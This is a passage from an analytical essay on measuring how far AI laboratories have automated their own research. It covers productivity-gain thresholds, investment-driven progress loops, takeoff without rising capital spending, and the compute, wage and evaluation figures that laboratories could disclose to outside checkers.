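| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point |
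|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort rises tenfold a year, not threefold | 32% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| AI makes staff four times as productive, but wages are a third of research costs | 15% | 3% |
| Productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4 | 15% | 17% over the last 4 |

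The published tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress would put the laboratories past the threshold already. But a fourfold gain is very probably too high, and Anthropic's assessment that its research isn't yet twice as fast would imply a gain below about 4% per point. The last row is invented, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. The laboratories seem more likely than not to have been below the threshold in mid-2026, though nobody can be confident of that from these data.

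The index scores are disputable too. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's score for its Mythos Preview model to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive jump than Anthropic's. His conversion may contain errors, since at least one older model's score in his chart doesn't match the public figure. If Anthropic's internal scores are too high, the same productivity gain would correspond to fewer real points, so the gain per point would be larger.

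The model also offers a way to use budget data directly. If a laboratory divides its money efficiently, the productivity gain per point is

gain per point = γ × (research inference's share of research spending).

Here γ measures how much an extra index point is worth compared with running more copies of the same model. Estimates based on a 2023 study put it between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, research inference would need about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold, and at least 29% to reach a gain of 9%. These shares are hard to reconcile with the low one that Cunningham and colleagues assume. The fourfold gain may be exaggerated, the old estimates of γ may be too low, or laboratories may not be dividing their money efficiently, which would not be surprising when spending on agents quadruples in two months. Laboratories could narrow these possibilities by publishing the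 share they spend on research inference.

### A boom can speed up AI progress by itself

AI progress can also accelerate because companies buy more chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening inside AI companies. They estimate that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 index points, more than a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

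Investors can start this loop before there is any revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of the laboratories' spending. An investment boom can therefore make AI improve faster even if AI systems do no research and investors are wrong about future profits. If capital spending doubles and better models then arrive sooner, that is no reason to credit automation.

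This kind of progress can end abruptly if investors stop paying. If we ignore the extra data customers provide, each index point would have to raise a laboratory's budget by more than about 15% for the loop to keep accelerating on revenue alone. There is little direct evidence of how much budgets respond. The calculation also assumes that a laboratory can buy more chips without raising their price. This is roughly true for one company but not for the whole industry at once, as the rise in chip rents in 2026 showed.

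### A takeoff without a surge in capex

A takeoff could also begin without any unusual rise in capital spending. If AI researchers found a training method that needed a third as much computing, their laboratory would gain as much as if it had tripled its training chips, without buying more.

Laboratories can also move chips between uses. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips doing reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59%. Chip use for other models rose by 17%, which replaced about 85% of the lost work because those models already had far more chips. Total use hardly changed, so outsiders could not have seen the shift. A laboratory could move chips from less useful experiments to automated researchers just as quickly.

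Even if a laboratory wanted far more chips, shortages of chips and power could stop it from getting them quickly. A sudden rise in demand would then lengthen queues and raise rents. Higher chip prices would eventually raise capital spending, but fixed-price contracts could delay this by a year or more.

A laboratory's chips limit what it can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, once algorithms outpace the available computing, improving them further doesn't help, so a takeoff on a fixed number of chips would soon stall. But researchers may have found so many such methods only because their computing kept growing. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that suit it.

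A laboratory in a takeoff would also very probably try to buy more chips, because each chip would be more valuable. A takeoff without a surge in capex therefore seems more plausible for a few months than for several years. Even so, the possibility makes flat spending weaker evidence against a takeoff. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a year without a doubling of capex lowered the observer's confidence in automation from 20% to 6%. If delays and software gains raise the chance of such a year under automation from 10% to 25%, confidence falls only to about 14%.

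### What laboratories would need to publish

Most of the missing figures are things that a laboratory already tracks or could measure without much trouble. Combining the proposals of Chan and colleagues with those of Cunningham and colleagues gives the following list:

- Research computing, split into final training runs, experiments and research inference. Laboratories should give the amounts as well as the growth, because a 100-fold rise means little without a starting point.
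- Customer inference, measured in the same way, to separate automation from the growth of the company.
- Research wages and staff numbers, with researchers separate from engineers and support staff.
- An index of the prices the laboratory pays for computing and labour, so that outsiders can calculate its research effort.
- The computing that trained each new model. Many laboratories stopped disclosing this in 2024, which is why estimates of algorithmic progress since then are so uncertain.
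- Agents' success on real research tasks, and how often people had to step in.

Even with all of these, it would be hard to tell whether a shortage of researchers or of chips limits research. A laboratory could find out by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra computing, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of extra staff. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both would be cheaper still. If doubling the researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips, adding AI researchers would also achieve little.

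Chan and colleagues consider the breakdown of computing highly sensitive because it would show competitors how much computing a laboratory has and how productively the laboratory uses it. The capital share reveals less. They suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish them as industry-wide totals.

Someone would also need to check the numbers, since a company that fears regulation might understate how much it has automated, and one seeking investors might overstate it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. Those evaluators would be well placed to check how Anthropic classifies its computing. OpenAI says it wants the law to require all such companies to track their progress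 in public.

Even good data could give little warning. Chan and colleagues point out that most of these figures measure automation that has already happened. AI could also do nearly all of a laboratory's research while one task that only people can do, such as choosing the overall direction, slows the rest. Automating that task might greatly speed up progress while barely changing the published figures.
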